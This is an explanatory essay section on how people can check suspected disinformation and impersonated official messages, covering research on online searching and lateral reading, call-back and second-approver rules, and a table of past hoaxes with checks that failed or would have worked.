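Media literacy campaigns often tell people to search online when they doubt a story. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, found in five experiments with Americans that searching can make people more likely to believe false stories. In one, 3,006 people judged articles within 48 hours of publication, and the researchers encouraged a random half to search online first. Those encouraged to search were 5.7 percentage points more likely to rate a false article as true, a relative increase of 19%.

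In another experiment, participants judged an article, searched online and judged it again. Of those who had correctly called a false article false, 17.6% changed their answer to true. Only 5.8% of those who had called it true changed their answer to false. The effect was about as large when new participants searched for the same articles three to six months later, so the lack of early fact-checks doesn't fully explain it.

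The wording of the search seems to explain more. Aslett and colleagues recorded the Google results that some participants saw. Of the searches that used a false article's exact headline or web address, 77% returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. For a false article warning of an "engineered famine", 63% of searches that included "engineered" returned unreliable sites, while none of the searches for famine without that word did. Belief in false articles rose mainly among people who saw poor results, though the researchers didn't assign the results at random, so other differences between people may have contributed.

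In *Query Smarter, Trust Better?*, Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 765 of these searches. People who correctly identified a false article searched more often than those who did not, 1.82 times on average against 1.53, and borrowed fewer words from its headline. Elsweiler and colleagues conclude that how people search matters more than whether they do. They also tested search pages designed to encourage better queries, but the pages had limited effect.

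A reader who doubts a mobilisation order is therefore better off looking for something that would have to exist if the order were real, such as a notice from the defence ministry or instructions from a local recruitment office. If they paste the dispatch into a search engine instead, the results will include pages that copied it. The searches that Aslett and colleagues recorded date from about 2021, before search engines routinely put AI-written answers above their links, so it isn't clear how large the effect would be today.

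Teachers have had more success with lateral reading, which means leaving an unfamiliar site to find out what others say about it. *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* summarises a trial across an urban school district in which whole classes, chosen at random, learned the technique. Students became significantly better at judging online material. According to the education magazine Edutopia, the trial involved 499 high school students and six 50-minute lessons.

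Short interventions do less. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 2,666 adults in Germany. Brief training in lateral reading or online searching produced small improvements in telling good information from bad, some of which could have been due to chance. Two weeks later, the trained groups did no better than the untrained one, partly because all the groups had improved. The researchers found no sign that searching backfired, whereas it did in the American experiments.

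Lateral reading can backfire when attackers take over a trusted channel. *Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science* (Panizza, Ronzani and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments with 5,387 people in a simulated social media feed. A pop-up that recommended lateral reading improved accuracy when participants didn't know the source. Looking up an unknown website may reveal that a lobby group runs it, but someone who looks up the Polish Press Agency will learn that it is Poland's national newswire, and may then trust the false dispatch more.

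When a claim comes from a well-known source, the useful question is who else has evidence for it. None of these trials tested whether people can learn to ask this about claims on a trusted outlet's own page. In the German trial, training in online searching tended to raise trust in trustworthy sources. That is usually good, but it could help an attacker who has hijacked one of them.

Readers can also ask an AI system to help. In the experiment behind *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), as summarized in *Althea* (2026), discussing news items with an AI immediately improved people's accuracy, but four weeks later they were significantly worse at detecting misinformation on their own. People who rely on an assistant may therefore be less able to catch a false report that has also misled the assistant.

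### Call-backs, second approvers and agreed phrases

Organisations can make checking compulsory. A common rule against payment fraud requires staff to phone a supplier before acting on an email that asks for payments to go to a new bank account. They must use a number the company already had. The fraudster may control the email account and be able to fake a convincing voice, but probably doesn't control that phone line.

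The case for call-back rules rests more on how the fraud works than on trials. The FBI's complaint centre recorded about $2.8 billion in losses from business email compromise in 2024, which shows that many payments go through without an effective check. Nobody has a comparable count of the payments that phone calls stopped, so the rules' success rate is unknown.

The person checking has to start the contact, because the fraudsters had arranged the video call that convinced the Hong Kong employee. This rule should apply to everyone, because a junior official will find it easier to call a minister back if the rule requires it than if the call looks like an accusation. Like the FBI's advice to call officials back, the rule fails if the attacker has taken over the phone number.

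Approval by a second person, which Hawaii adopted after its false missile alert, adds little if the second person relies on the first one's judgement. In a 2021 study, Westbrook and colleagues observed how nurses double-checked medicines at a children's hospital. The second nurse almost always knew the first nurse's answer before checking it, and compulsory double-checks were not associated with fewer errors. This was an observational study in a different setting, but an editor who gets the message "PM has announced mobilisation, please approve" is in much the same position as the second nurse.

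Approval works better if the second person checks the evidence independently. At the Polish Press Agency, an approver could have asked the colleague whose login was used to submit the dispatch, and that colleague would have known nothing about it. Asking in person or by phone would have been safest, since the attackers could have answered a message sent through the publishing system.

The best-known success of a private question was at the carmaker Ferrari. In July 2024, Bloomberg reported that an executive had received a call about a confidential deal from someone who sounded like the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The executive asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. One case is weak evidence of how often the method works, especially because companies are more willing to talk about frauds they stopped than frauds that succeeded.

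An agreed phrase has the same strength as Ferrari's question, because cloning a person's voice doesn't reveal what that person knows. But a phrase is no longer secret once someone has spoken it to an impostor. An attacker could also call the real official during the impersonation and get the phrase from them. Armed forces reduce the first risk with single-use codes. Phrases suit families and small teams but can't protect a public announcement, because an attacker would also know a phrase known to millions.

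### Applying the checks to known cases

For each case, the table lists a check that would have seemed sensible but misled the reader, and one that would have worked. Times marked "estimate" are judgements of how long a check would have taken. The other times come from the record of each case.

| Case | Check that would have misled | Check that would have worked | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| False AP tweet, 2013 | Watching share prices fall | Reporters at the White House | First clear corrections after just over 2 minutes |
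| Hawaii missile alert, 2018 | Turning on the television, which carried the same alert | The emergency agency's social media accounts | 13 minutes; officials knew after 2 |
| Forged letter on a Polish academy's site, 2020 | Finding the story on other hacked news sites | Phoning the academy | Minutes (estimate) |
| Zelensky "surrender", 2022 | Comparing the Ukraine 24 ticker with Segodnya's website | Zelensky's own video | Online by 12:59; start of the hijack unclear |
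| Fake Putin address, 2023 | Another station carrying Mir's programmes | A national broadcaster with its own studio | Minutes (estimate) |
| Streaming boxes in the UAE, 2023 | Changing channels | The BBC's website on a phone | About a minute (estimate) |
| SEC bitcoin post, 2024 | News stories quoting the post | The SEC's website | Immediately; first denial after 15 minutes |
| Polish mobilisation dispatch, 2024 | Websites that had copied the dispatch | The prime minister's office | About 15 minutes for the public denial |
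| Pakistani spokesman video, 2025 | Comparing several Indian newsrooms' reports | Pakistani television's coverage of the briefing | Under an hour (estimate); fact-check the next day |
| Fake Daily Telegraph front page, 2025 | Asking the foreign minister's office | The newspaper's real edition of 10 May | Available five days before the speech |
| White House arrest photograph, 2026 | Asking the White House press office | The homeland security secretary's earlier version | Already online for about 30 minutes |
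| Sacramento stadium attack post, 2026 | The fire department's account | Emergency services in Santa Clara | Minutes (estimate) |

The checks that worked mostly relied on sources that would have known about the event directly. Santa Clara's emergency services would have known about an attack in their city, and the newspaper's archive holds what it printed. The misleading checks relied on sources that repeated the claim or that the attacker also controlled.

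The table relies on hindsight. A reader at the time wouldn't have known which channel had failed, and someone who distrusted the Polish Press Agency could reasonably have wondered whether hackers had also reached the government's accounts. Under the counting rule, if a reader assumes at most one failure, a denial from the prime minister's office contradicts the agency but doesn't show which of them is right. The reader needs a third source with its own information, such as the army, to decide between them.

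### When there is no time to wait

People should sometimes act before a warning is confirmed. Suppose acting does harm *C* whether or not the warning is true, and ignoring a true warning does harm *L*. If acting prevents all of *L*, a person should act when the probability that the warning is true exceeds *C*/*L*. If sheltering does 1 unit of harm and staying exposed to a real missile does 100, the threshold is 1%. In the example at the start of this section, the probability is 50% after a single report and falls to 5% if the broadcaster is silent, so it stays well above the threshold in both cases.

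A soldier who surrenders on a false order may be captured or killed, and can't undo the decision. If obeying would do half as much harm as ignoring a true order, the soldier should wait until the order is more than 50% likely to be real, and a single report from a television ticker isn't enough. Soldiers can also ask their commanding officer, who would normally pass on such an order.

Waiting for confirmation is much more dangerous in some cases than in others. Hawaii's emergency planners had told residents to expect less than 15 minutes' warning of a North Korean missile. The agency publicly denied the threat 13 minutes after the false alert, so a family that waited for confirmation before looking for shelter would have used up most of that time. The sensible course was to take shelter and check from there. The false Polish mobilisation was supposed to start a month later, so a reader lost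 nothing by waiting an hour to confirm it.

Between these extremes are decisions such as buying bitcoin after the SEC's post. A trader who waited for the agency's website to confirm the approval would have missed part of the price rise if the news had been true, but one who bought at once risked losing money when the price fell after the agency's correction. There is no time to check an earthquake warning, which may come only seconds before the shaking, and taking cover does almost no harm if the warning is false.

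Attackers can exploit the advice to act first. The fake Putin address told people in three regions to leave their homes, and an evacuation on that scale would have blocked roads and might have endangered people. Whether to confirm a message before acting depends on the action requested. Staying indoors for 15 minutes is low-risk even if the alert is false. Driving somewhere, sending money, opening a link or giving out a code may be what the attacker wants, so people should confirm those requests first unless the danger is visible.

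Most people won't do much checking. *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment* notes that people often read news on their phones while doing something else, and that many seldom look for further information. Asking everyone to phone an official would also fail in a crisis, because the calls would jam the lines, as they did in Hawaii.

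Governments could make the check quicker by publishing every emergency order both on the usual alert system and, at the same time, on a fixed web page or radio frequency run by a different department with its own staff, logins and equipment. If 95% of real orders appeared on this second channel within a minute, an order's absence after a minute would be as strong a sign that it was false as a broadcaster's silence after an hour was in the earlier example. An attacker would have to break into both systems to make a false order look genuine.

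At that rate, the second channel would also fail to confirm one real order in 20. The true failure rate might be higher, because power cuts and damaged networks are most likely during the disasters in which people need the orders. Officials would therefore have to tell the public that a missing confirmation is a reason to delay surrendering, paying or travelling, but not to leave a shelter.
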